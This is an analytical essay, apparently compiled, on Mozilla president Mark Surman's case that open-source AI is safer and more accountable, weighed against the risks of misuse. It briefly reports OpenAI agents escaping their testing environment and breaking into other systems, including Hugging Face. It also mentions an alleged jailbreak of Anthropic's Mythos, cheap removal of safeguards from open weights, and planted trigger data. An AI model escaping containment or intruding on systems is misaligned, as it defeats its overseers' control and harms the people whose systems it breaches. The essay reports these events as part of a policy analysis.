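# Mark Surman on open-source AI and safety

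## Who Mark Surman is and what "trustworthy" and "open" AI mean

Mark Surman is the president of Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned group of organizations behind the Firefox web browser. Since 2023 he has argued in essays, interviews and public letters that AI is safer when outsiders can inspect it, run it and change it. He has also argued that a few companies hold too much power over AI, and that this is a more pressing concern than a machine becoming too powerful to control.

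Mark Surman is part of a wider dispute over who should have access to capable AI models. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish models for anyone to download, which lets strangers study and build on them, but also misuse them in ways the developer can neither see nor stop. Surman favors openness and argues for it in terms of what he and Mozilla call "trustworthy AI." Both "open" and "trustworthy" have stricter and looser meanings, and some of his claims hold up better under one meaning than the other.

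### Surman's roles and Mozilla's structure

Surman joined Mozilla in 2008, according to *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*, an interview with him in MIT Sloan Management Review. He was executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, the charity that heads the Mozilla group, for 15 years. Before that he was the founding director of telecentre.org, a $26 million program that connected community technology centers in more than 30 countries. He also sits on the board of ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for keeping online platforms safe, according to Mozilla's biography of him.

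Surman was both president and executive director of the Mozilla Foundation in May 2023, when he gave his clearest definition of trustworthy AI in an interview. In 2024, Nabiha Syed, who had run the news organization The Markup, replaced him as executive director, and Mozilla announced that he would become full-time president. Since June 2026, he has also been president of Mozilla.org, a new nonprofit with the same name as Mozilla's website.

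The name "Mozilla" covers all of these bodies and several companies. According to Mozilla's wiki, the Foundation makes grants and appoints most of the board of Mozilla.org. Mozilla.org owns the companies and the trademarks, decides how to divide money among the parts, and pays the Foundation an annual grant. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, Mozilla.ai builds open-source tools for software developers who work with AI, and Mozilla Ventures invests in startups. Mozilla also has a company for the Thunderbird email program and a platform for sharing datasets, called Mozilla Data Collective. Surman told MIT Sloan Management Review that foundations owning companies are common in Europe, and named Lego, Ikea and Bosch as examples.

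Syed still runs the Foundation. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of Mozilla Corporation in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025), and Mohamed Nanabhay heads Mozilla Ventures. It is unclear who leads Mozilla.ai. John Dickerson took over as chief executive in March 2025, and he has that title in the wiki, which covers events up to June 2026. But Mozilla's undated page on Mozilla.ai's leadership lists a chief of staff and a vice president of engineering, and no chief executive. Surman is one of the two board members listed there.

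This structure gives Surman a business interest in the argument. Dickerson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that his job was to turn Mozilla.ai from a research lab into a company with revenue and outside investors. Mozilla's strategy for 2026 to 2028 holds the whole group to a "double bottom line" of mission and money, and puts open-source AI for developers first among its three areas of work. Surman's interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, but not to dismiss what he says, since the companies he criticizes have far more money at stake in closed models.

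### Trustworthy AI

Surman told the news site Semafor that trustworthy AI comes down to agency and accountability (Louise Matsakis, *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*, 2023).

Agency means that people can steer a system that affects them. Surman's example was YouTube's recommender, the software that picks which video to offer next. A user who can tell it to show less of something, or nothing violent, is training the system back, which he called probably the simplest way to think about agency.

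Surman said the people who deploy an AI system should be held accountable when it does harm, partly because that prospect pushes them to think about safety beforehand. His examples of harm were biased decisions about loans, job interviews or government benefits, and broader damage such as the spread of misinformation.

Both halves of the definition concern the relation between those who run a system and the people it affects. They suit cases like a bank assessing loan applicants, but work less well when the danger comes from the user. A fraudster who can make a model do exactly what he wants has full agency, and holding the deployer accountable requires knowing who the deployer is. Much of the argument over the safety of downloadable models is about such cases.

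*Creating Trustworthy AI*, Mozilla's 2020 white paper, took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group that advised the European Union. It defined the term as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that takes account of accountability, agency and well-being. The paper used "AI" very broadly, for everything from simple algorithms to complex learning systems, and even for the people who maintain them. That helps explain why Surman was still using recommenders and loan decisions as examples in 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out. The overview on Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) page lists monopoly and centralization first among the problems, so the worry about concentrated power predates the current generation of chatbots.

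Open source had a less steady place in Mozilla's thinking. While Mozilla was settling on the theme, a May 2019 blog post shortlisted accountability, agency, rights and open source as concerns. By August, only agency and accountability remained as the outcomes to aim for. Open source came back in February 2024, when Surman, Bdeir and colleagues updated the white paper in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*. They kept the original's two-part definition and four levers (the norms of AI developers, new products, consumer awareness and regulation), but wrote that they had since come to see open source and broad market access as "key ingredients" for agency and accountability. They also described themselves as "AI realists," disagreeing both with people who want no regulation and with people who think AI threatens humanity's existence and must be constrained.

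So in this scheme openness is a means to trustworthy AI, not part of its definition. Someone can want agency and accountability as much as Surman does and still doubt that publishing models is the way to get them. An openly published model can also fail to provide either, for instance if a bank uses it to turn down loans unfairly and offers no appeal. The 2024 update partly acknowledges this, saying that open source alone will not cure all of AI's problems.

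Surman has since tied his definition of trustworthy AI more closely to his remedy, openness. In the later interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, he said that accountability requires clear rules about who is responsible and systems transparent enough for people to diagnose what went wrong. The need for transparency seems to favor openness, but a regulator or auditor with confidential access to a closed model could do some of the same diagnosis, so the case for openness needs a separate argument.

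### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Most of the dispute concerns foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Developers can build many different products on them. A foundation model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The weights start out more or less random, and during training a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. When training ends, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further.

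Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's product or interface, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer holds back. For an AI system to be open source in the strict sense, anyone must also be allowed to use, study, modify and share it, and the developer must have released enough to make this possible in practice.

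The strict sense of "open" comes from software, where it is easier to apply. A programmer writes source code, a computer turns it into a working program, and anyone who has the source code can read what the program does and change it. A model's weights are more like the finished program, because nobody can read them line by line and see why the model answers as it does. The training data and training code that produced the weights are separate and often secret. People have argued for years about how much of this a developer must release before it is fair to call a model "open". In 2024, Mozilla co-hosted the Columbia Convening, a meeting of researchers on the question, and the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI.

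Surman has recently described openness in AI as a matter of degree. In August 2026 he wrote a Mozilla blog post, *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, presenting a paper that he and others published in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. The paper divides an AI system into components, including data, code, weights and documentation, and examines how open each one is. A developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private, or publish the code but say little about how the model was tested. The paper does not name one correct level of openness.

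In practice, Surman and Mozilla often use the term "open-source" less carefully. The 2024 update lists Llama, Falcon and Mistral as open-source models, although the three have downloadable weights in common. In a February 2025 interview for Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump*, the reporter asked about the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Surman welcomed "highly performing open-source models." DeepSeek had published its weights but not its training data. Many people in the industry use the term this way, but it matters more in Surman's case because he bases claims about safety on what outsiders can see.

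Suppose a company publishes a language model's weights and the code to run it, but keeps the training data secret. A bank uses the model to screen loan applications, and a researcher suspects that it gives lower scores to people from certain neighborhoods.

The researcher can download the model and run it on her own machines without asking permission. She can write a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the address and compare the scores. A customer of a closed model could try much the same test, but the owner might change the model partway through or close the account. The researcher's copy stays the same, and other people can repeat her work on an identical one. She can also look inside the model as it runs to see which internal signals respond to the address. If she finds a problem, she can train the model further on corrected examples, check whether the gap in scores shrinks,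 and share the repaired version if the license allows it.

Without the training data, she can't find out where the bias came from. It may have come from the original text or from the later rounds of training that developers use to shape a model's answers. She also can't check whether the data contained private medical records, copyrighted books, or the questions from the tests on which the company advertises its scores. She can't search it for documents that somebody planted to make the model misbehave in response to a trigger. And she can't rebuild the model from scratch without the suspect material, even if somebody paid for the computing.

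She also cannot learn from the weights how the bank used the model. The bank chose the model's instructions, the score below which it refuses a loan, and whether a human checks the result. Similarly, in the framework that Surman presents, safety depends as much on the deployment, safeguards and governance around a model as on the model itself. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the bank's records, which even a fully open developer cannot publish.

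People with worse motives get the same access as the researcher. Further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and once copies are circulating, the company cannot recall them.

In a June 2026 essay for *Fortune*, *Mozilla President* (2026), Surman wrote that with open-source AI "anyone can look under the hood," and that this transparency is what can make AI safe and accountable. That is about half true for a model like the one in the example, because the researcher can examine its inner workings but cannot find out how the company built it.

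### The main statements, 2023 to 2026

Surman wrote or said some of the following alone and shared authorship or signature of others, while Mozilla issued the rest as an organization.

- March 22, 2023 (co-written): Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, announce a community to build trustworthy open-source AI tools independently of the tech giants.
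- May 26, 2023 (Surman alone): the Semafor interview defines trustworthy AI as agency and accountability.
- October 2023 (co-signed): the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness defends open approaches to AI.
- November 2023 (Surman alone): the blog post *A Third Way on AI* responds to President Biden's executive order on AI.
- November 8, 2023 (Mozilla): a written statement goes to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum.
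- February 22, 2024 (co-written, published by Mozilla): *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* adds open source to the program of the 2020 white paper.
- September 30, 2024 (Mozilla, credited to Surman on Mozilla's *Mark Surman* page): *Public AI* calls for AI resources that serve the public, as a counterpart to commercial AI.
- February 2025 (Surman alone): the Tech Brew interview urges the United States to invest more in its own open-source AI.
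- 2025 (Surman alone): the blog post *Rewiring Mozilla* sets out the group's strategy for AI.
- January 8, 2026 (Mozilla): Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* (2026) lays out an open-source AI strategy.
- June 29, 2026 (Surman alone): the *Fortune* essay urges Canada, the European Union and other "middle powers" to back open-source AI.
- July 2026 (Mozilla): the organization's first report on open-source AI judges the technology ready for use, by the account of Hogg (2026), in *What tech leaders should take from Mozilla's inaugural open source AI report*.
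- August 20, 2026 (Surman alone, on a co-written paper): *A New Framework for Open Source AI* treats openness as a matter of degree.
- September 16, 2026 (Mozilla): Mozilla announces a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral.

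## The argument that openness makes AI safer and more accountable

Surman made his broadest case for openness in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter signed by 1,821 people. According to *Openness as Antidote*, an account by Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, he drafted the letter with Ayah Bdeir, then also at Mozilla, and Camille François of Columbia in October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit.

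### What the Joint Statement claimed

The signatories granted that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that inexpert developers can deploy them badly. They defended openness anyway, on three premises:

- Wider scrutiny makes technology safer, because more people find more of its flaws.
- Openly releasing AI models allows that scrutiny.
- People abuse closed technology too, and inexpert developers also deploy it badly.

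The signatories grouped access with scrutiny, writing that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous." But the two can occur separately, since an auditor can examine a model that the public can't download, and a model can be available for download without anyone examining it.

The more modest of the letter's two conclusions is that tight, proprietary control of AI models is not the only way to protect society from large-scale harm. The signatories called the opposite view "naive at best, dangerous at worst." Their premises support this conclusion well. If people also abuse closed products, keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety, and if scrutiny finds flaws, it offers another way to reduce harm. But even someone who wants developers to withhold their most capable models could accept this conclusion.

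The letter ends with a strong conclusion, that for AI safety and security, "openness is an antidote, not a poison." This holds only if scrutiny prevents more harm than open access makes possible, and none of the letter's premises compares the two. Open and closed models may both carry risks, but that doesn't show which are safer.

The signatories wrote that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released," and asked for investment in a range of approaches. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies had published model weights, as well as the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The 1,821 signatures are good evidence of support for transparency, but much weaker evidence that everyone who signed wanted companies to publish the weights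 of their most capable models.

### Finding out who is liable

The letter contains little about how openness leads to accountability. Surman (2023) supplied part of that argument in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate dated November 8.

He asked the senators to consider a company that provides mental health services. The company takes a pre-trained model from a leading AI lab, trains it further, and offers it as a chatbot to people who are struggling. The chatbot then gives advice that harms a user's mental health. He asked whether the lab or the company would be liable.

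Surman thought responsibility for a fault depended on where it arose and who could best prevent it. Some faults, such as prejudice or a tendency to make things up, are already in the model when the lab supplies it. The company that offers the product to users may be able to reduce them, but the lab can usually do so more effectively. Other faults come from the particular use, and the company has to deal with those. Surman was therefore skeptical of rules that cover only that company. He wanted a process that would reveal harm, trace it to its cause, and hold people responsible for fixing it.

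Openness helps most with tracing a harm to its source. If a lab has published the original model's weights, an investigator can send the same messages to that model and to the chatbot a company built on it. If both encourage a user with an eating disorder to skip meals, the fault probably began with the lab. If only the chatbot does, the investigator would look at the company's further training or its instructions to the model. With a closed model, the lab might have changed or withdrawn the original since the harm occurred, and the investigator would have to ask a possible defendant for a copy. Surman also noted that open models had helped researchers test closed ones.

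The comparison still requires the company's version of the model and its records of the conversations, and the lab's openness provides neither. If the lab were closed, a court could still order it to hand over the original model. Even with full access, it is hard to find the cause of a bad answer inside a model, and Surman told the senators that this would take technical advances. Openness makes an investigation easier and less dependent on the lab's goodwill, but it can't replace legal powers to get evidence from the company.

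Surman's two aims for liability law are also in some tension. He asked the Senate to treat open-source developers proportionately, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyze public-interest and community projects. He argued that a small nonprofit is in a different position from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy, and that some companies use openness as a facade. But if the lab in his example were a small nonprofit, a lenient rule might leave the injured user knowing exactly what went wrong but unable to recover anything from the developer responsible.

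### From the model to the whole system

A chatbot's safety depends on the choices of the company that builds it as well as on the lab's model. Mozilla and Columbia emphasized this point in later work. In February 2024 they brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the first Columbia Convening, and Surman co-wrote the resulting paper with Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* distinguishes a model, which consists of data, code and weights, from the system people use, which also has an interface, standing instructions and often filters. It argues that safety measures belong to the system more than to the model. A model usually lacks information about what someone will do with its answer, while a developer who builds a chatbot on an open model knows the setting and can add a filter to suit it.

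The framework reached a wider readership in 2026 through *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a *Communications of the ACM* paper that Surman co-wrote, with François as first author. The paper again assesses safety at the level of the whole system. It treats openness as a matter of degree and sets no required level, so a regulator could use it to argue for withholding a component as easily as for releasing it. In his August 2026 Mozilla blog post about the paper, Surman wrote that the details of what developers share determine "whether openness delivers on its promise of safety, competition, and accountability." This claim is more careful than calling openness an antidote, because it accepts that some kinds of openness may not bring those benefits.

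Surman was among more than 45 people who met in San Francisco in November 2024 to work on the components that make AI systems safe, according to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024). The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), describe a practical disadvantage of open models. Closed models usually come with some content filters, but a developer who downloads an open model has to find filters and combine them, and many of the available tools don't work with each other. The participants also found too few multilingual safety tests and limited defenses for AI agents, which take actions such as booking travel or changing code.

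ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), the nonprofit on whose board Surman sits, tries to supply such parts. The idea is that a small platform can take a shared tool for detecting, say, child sexual abuse material, inspect how it works and adapt it, instead of having to build its own. Juliet Shen, a ROOST staff member, co-wrote the 2025 proceedings.

ROOST is a good practical case for openness, since a widely available safety tool plausibly prevents more harm than it causes. But a content filter is very different from a powerful general-purpose model. A company could publish its filters and keep its models closed, so even if ROOST succeeds, that would not show that publishing model weights is safe. A filter also helps only if the person running the system wants to use it.

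### How much outsiders can see and repair

AI research offers good evidence that scrutiny finds flaws. François and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, a set of tools for breaking down the internal activity of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models into patterns that people can try to interpret. Outsiders can't do this work without the weights. Some simpler safety measurements require the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, and François and colleagues noted that the interface to the closed model GPT-4 did not provide them.

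Flaws are harder to repair in open-weight models than in open-source software. When a researcher finds a security hole in a web server program, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and the people who run the program have a strong reason to install it because the hole exposes them to attack. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but someone who uses the model to write scams has no reason to switch to one that refuses. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that community review generally makes open-source software more secure, while open weights let users remove safeguards with minimal effort.

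Outsiders can also examine a model without a public release. Basdevant and colleagues write that a developer can give auditors access before the public, allow only approved people to download the weights, or offer researchers a special interface for training the model further. They also cite a 2023 proposal by three advocacy groups for independent audits with full access to data.

Auditors with that kind of access could learn things that the public can't learn from weights. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases. None of them came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, meaning an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. But developers can release more. In the same edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian,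 describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. The Open Source Initiative summed up its view in the title *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026).

Public release still has one clear advantage over private audits because nobody has to approve the auditor. A company that grants access can choose friendly researchers, limit what they test, or end the arrangement when the results are embarrassing. Once the weights are public, researchers the company would never have invited can examine the model and publish their findings. Laws could give auditors similar independence, but only in the jurisdictions that pass them.

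People who are allowed to inspect an AI model may still be unable to. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) distinguishes between what a developer releases, what other people can do with it, and the benefits that follow. A license may allow anyone to modify a model, for example, even if most people can't afford the computing power to do it. For Surman's argument, the number of open releases is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny. It would be more useful to know how many independent people tested each model and whether anyone fixed the problems they found.

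### Misuse after release

Openness can also cause harm. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) notes that it enables independent oversight but also lets adversaries save years of work and billions of dollars building rival systems. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concentrates on misuse. It says that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that removing their safeguards takes little money or effort. Licenses do little to prevent misuse. Meta's prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

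Surman and Mozilla don't dispute the main facts. Basdevant and colleagues, including Surman, wrote that once a model's weights are public, "safeguarding it with current alignment methods is worthless," because a malicious actor can undo the safeguards with very cheap training. They listed how to address this as an open question. In July 2026 Mozilla signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against broad restrictions on open models. Its signatories acknowledged that the original developer can't control weights once they are released.

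The view that safety belongs to the whole system has a serious problem, because whoever downloads a model also chooses the system around it. The view suits a hospital or a bank, which wants its system to be safe and can add protections. But Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice hotline from the same open model. He uses the example to argue that the software around the model matters more than the model. The example also shows that this software offers no protection against the scammer, who controls it.

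Krikorian's main reply to the misuse objection is that closed models offer less control than they seem to. A lab can revoke access only for its own customers, and he argues that the people critics of open models worry about were never customers. About two million open models are already on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing them, and most of the labs that publish the most capable ones are outside US jurisdiction. This is a strong argument that an American rule would not make open models disappear, but it does less to justify releasing new ones. Criminals can sign up for commercial AI services, and a lab that catches them can close their accounts. A developer can also still decide not to publish a new model.

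Another reply, from the signatories of the July 2026 letter, was that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. François and colleagues cite a precedent from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported a general consensus among security experts that openly sharing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. CISA added that nobody can foresee every use of AI.

An incident that month gave the reply some support. AI agents from OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into other systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Columbia IGP, Hugging Face could not determine the extent of the intrusion or stop it with closed models from American labs, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model to help analyze and contain it. The incident shows that closed development has its own dangers, as the Joint Statement's signatories had argued, and that an open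 model can be valuable to a defender in an emergency. But one case can't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, and closed labs could also meet some of this need by approving defenders for special access in advance.

### How much risk a release adds

People can agree that open models are sometimes dangerous and still disagree about how much danger a particular release adds. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. Basdevant and colleagues summarize a six-step method for assessing it, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others published in February 2024. For Krikorian's scam-call operation, the steps might look like this:

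1. Specify the threat. Criminals use a downloaded model to phone older people and pose as their bank.
2. Find out how much of this fraud happens without open models, through human callers or closed models.
3. Identify the existing defenses, such as call blocking and banks' checks on unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes things worse, for example by making the calls cheaper or more convincing.
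5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added fraud.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed work on the risks of open models and often found the evidence lacking. That was a reasonable criticism of people who treated openness as inherently dangerous, but it did not show that open models were safe, and AI has become far more capable since early 2024. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against waiting for it. They cited the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written with experts from 30 countries, which has a chapter on the risks of open-weight models. They also described a broad consensus that future models would probably give significant help to people with average expertise who wanted to create pathogens or automate cyberattacks.

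Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* puts open models about four months behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues had cited a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The short gap helps the case for openness in one way, because an open model seldom gives people an ability that no closed model already has. But the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse and strengthen its safeguards, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open one. If a closed model becomes able to help with something dangerous, defenders may have only about four months to prepare before someone releases a comparable open model, which nobody can then withdraw.

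Judging open models by marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. People compare each new model with the tools that already exist, including earlier open models, so every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

Surman claimed in June 2026 that transparency can make AI "safe and accountable by design". This goes too far for open-weight models, because transparency does not stop someone from retraining a downloaded model to do harm. It can still help a hospital discover that its chatbot gives bad advice, and help an investigator work out why.

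Özcan and colleagues would have developers assess a model's risks before release and publish the weights only if there is credible evidence that they can reduce those risks. The signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms," which means restrictions would wait for evidence of harm. Waiting is reasonable when a developer can correct its mistakes afterward, but it is much riskier with the most capable open-weight models, because nobody can take the weights back once they are published.

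## The warning about concentrated power and the alternatives Mozilla funds

Surman also argues for openness because he worries about concentrated power, an argument that would hold even if open models were no safer than closed ones. When Matsakis asked in May 2023 what worried him about AI, he said that the gap between people's interests and those of the platforms worried him "much more than the fear of god-like AI." He added that AI would be powerful, but that "the immediate concern" was that a few companies controlled it.

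Across his essays and interviews, the argument has four steps:

1. A few companies control the most capable AI and the computing power behind it.
2. Their control lets them set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.
3. Competition would spread that power.
4. Competitors need building blocks that anyone can use, such as open models, tools and data.

In March 2023, Surman and Draief pointed out that the big platforms had provided the computing power and much of the money behind most of the new AI models. By January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to PitchBook figures in Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026).

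But OpenAI and Anthropic were startups not long ago, and they entered the market with closed models and investors' money, so open building blocks are not the only way in. Surman would reply that these companies had open science to build on. He told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla*, that the tradition of open science was why AI had advanced so fast, and that OpenAI had then chosen to become closed, perhaps partly for safety but largely for commercial gain.

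The second step holds for any business that builds on a closed model. The business has to accept the owner's prices and rules, and its product may stop working if the owner withdraws the model. Competition helps because the business can switch to another company's model.

Competition could also make AI less safe. In the Semafor interview, Surman complained that companies were releasing AI to huge numbers of people without thinking about side effects, and more rivals would give each company more reason to rush. A company might also build a system that gives it enormous power and then lose control of it, so the danger of concentrated power does not replace the danger of AI that nobody can control. Surman ranked the two dangers in 2023. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their testing environment in July 2026 makes it harder to postpone dealing with the danger of uncontrollable AI.

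### The Firefox comparison

Surman's main evidence that open building blocks can break a monopoly is Mozilla's own history. In his November post "Rewiring Mozilla" (Mozilla, 2025), he wrote that Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95 percent of the browser market 25 years earlier, and that Firefox cut this to 55 percent within a few years. He had previously given the starting figure as 98 percent in ITPro's *Inside Mozilla’s mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*.

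Firefox did not do this alone, since Apple and Google also released browsers during those years. Google's Chrome, which was built on an open-source project, eventually became dominant, so open code helped end one company's dominance and then helped another company take its place.

AI also differs from browsers in ways that make the feat harder to repeat. A browser runs on the user's own computer, so each additional user costs its maker almost nothing. An AI company has to pay for enormous amounts of computing to train a leading model, and someone has to pay for more each time the model answers a question. Publishing the weights spares other people the cost of training the model, but not of running it. Mozilla's llamafile tool lets people run models on their own machines, but it helps mainly with smaller ones. AI developers also need huge amounts of data, which browser makers did not.

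Large companies also have an advantage in distribution. Microsoft put Explorer on every Windows computer, and today's large companies can put their AI into search engines, phones and office software that people already use. As an example of how much distribution matters, Surman told Hendrix that Firefox use rose by about 50 percent in Germany and 30 percent in France after the European Union's Digital Markets Act required some companies to offer people a choice of browser. Firefox was already open source, and its use rose because the law put it in front of people.

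One difference in Surman's favor is that developers can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of code, so a good open model can win customers quickly.

### After the bubble

On January 30, 2026, Surman published an essay in the *Guardian* comparing the AI boom to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He wrote that the dot-com crash destroyed $1.7 trillion in market value, but that web 2.0, open-source software, Firefox and Wikipedia emerged from it. He said that when the AI bubble bursts, people can either rebuild "the same monopolistic model" or "design an economy that's pro-human and values-driven."

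The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, published a reply by Worstall, *The difference between it'll happen and we must plan it to happen*. He agreed that AI might be in a bubble and that people often do better on the second attempt. But he thought it arrogant to think anyone could design how eight billion people deal with one another. He argued that markets improve because people try everything and then do more of what works. He also asked whose values the new economy would follow.

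Firefox gives both of them some support. Mozilla's founders deliberately set out to serve the public interest, but Firefox was also one experiment among many, and users were free to ignore it. The timing fits Surman's story less well, since Mozilla celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2023, which means it began before the crash.

In August 2024, Surman had given Hendrix a version of the dot-com story closer to Worstall's. Investors put too much money into fiber-optic cable, he said, and some lost it, but the cable later made a richer internet possible. Nobody had to plan that outcome, but relying on it again would be risky because an AI crash would leave behind data centers, many of which belong to the companies Surman worries about. Those companies could also survive a crash more easily than the startups Mozilla invests in. This seems a better reason for planning ahead than the dot-com story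 itself.

### The Mythos suspension and the middle powers

By June 2026, Surman was also worried about governments. In his *Fortune* essay that month, he wrote that the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, had unnerved governments and companies around the world. He proposed that "middle powers" such as Canada and European Union members form a coalition to build open-source AI.

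The suspension began on June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to the general public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or any foreign person in the United States. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release.

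The government's order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected that the jailbreak it had seen was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

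Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recounts that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, the day after Surman's essay appeared. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick said he could bring the controls back. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch."

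Surman was right that one government could cut off technology that people elsewhere relied on. But this changes his argument, because a hospital in Toronto would gain little from a wider choice of American companies if the US government could send each of them the same letter. Sobhan notes that OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The hospital would need a supplier outside the United States or a model it had already downloaded.

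A downloaded model would have kept working through an order like this one, as long as the hospital didn't run it on an American company's cloud. But if the administration was right about the jailbreak, it had good reason to want the models switched off, which is impossible once a model's weights are published.

### Who supplies the open models

Among the figures Surman used in the *Fortune* essay to show that open source was a realistic basis for such a coalition was an estimate that open-source software had created more than $8.8 trillion in value for the firms that use it, which would otherwise have to spend 3.5 times more on software. The estimate covers software, not AI models, and does not measure who gained power. Surman told Hendrix that open-source programs such as Linux and Apache "sit underneath every company that's been built," which includes the tech giants. Open building blocks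 can therefore be very useful and still leave a few companies in control of a market.

The other figure came from a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many AI models. Surman wrote that open-source models had grown from 1 or 2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent by mid-2025. *State of AI* (2026) reports those numbers for Chinese open-weight models alone. Their weekly share was as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and later reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7 percent, and closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent.

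The mistake matters because Surman was calling for an alternative to both Silicon Valley and China's AI labs, and much of the growth he cited came from the Chinese labs.

OpenRouter is also only one service. *The State of AI*, from a16z, the venture capital firm that co-wrote the study, says OpenRouter serves more than five million developers and offers over 300 models. But developers who sign up to compare models are probably more willing than most to try an open one. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open models on their own machines.

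More recent evidence about China supports this. Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use by mid-2026, according to the market research firm Sacra (Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads by March 2026.

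Scientists show a similar preference. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made up 49.9 percent of open-weight choices in research papers that used a single family of models. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of these papers and OpenAI's open-weight model in 0.7 percent. The study warns against reading the rise of open-weight models as a broad movement toward open science.

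Large companies like Alibaba, Google and Meta can afford to give models away, and may do so to weaken a rival or attract developers to their other products. In 2024 Surman told Hendrix that Meta's Llama and smaller models from the big companies made him hopeful. By January 2026 he was warning that large firms back open source to dominate the market. "They will eat you if you're not careful," he said, as quoted by Miciano in *Mozilla bets on an open-source counterweight in the global AI race*.

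An open release is permanent. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, everyone who had downloaded Qwen could keep using and improving it. But they would have to find someone else to pay for training its successor, and the old model would soon fall behind. Open weights therefore spread power over existing models much better than power over future ones.

### What Mozilla has paid for

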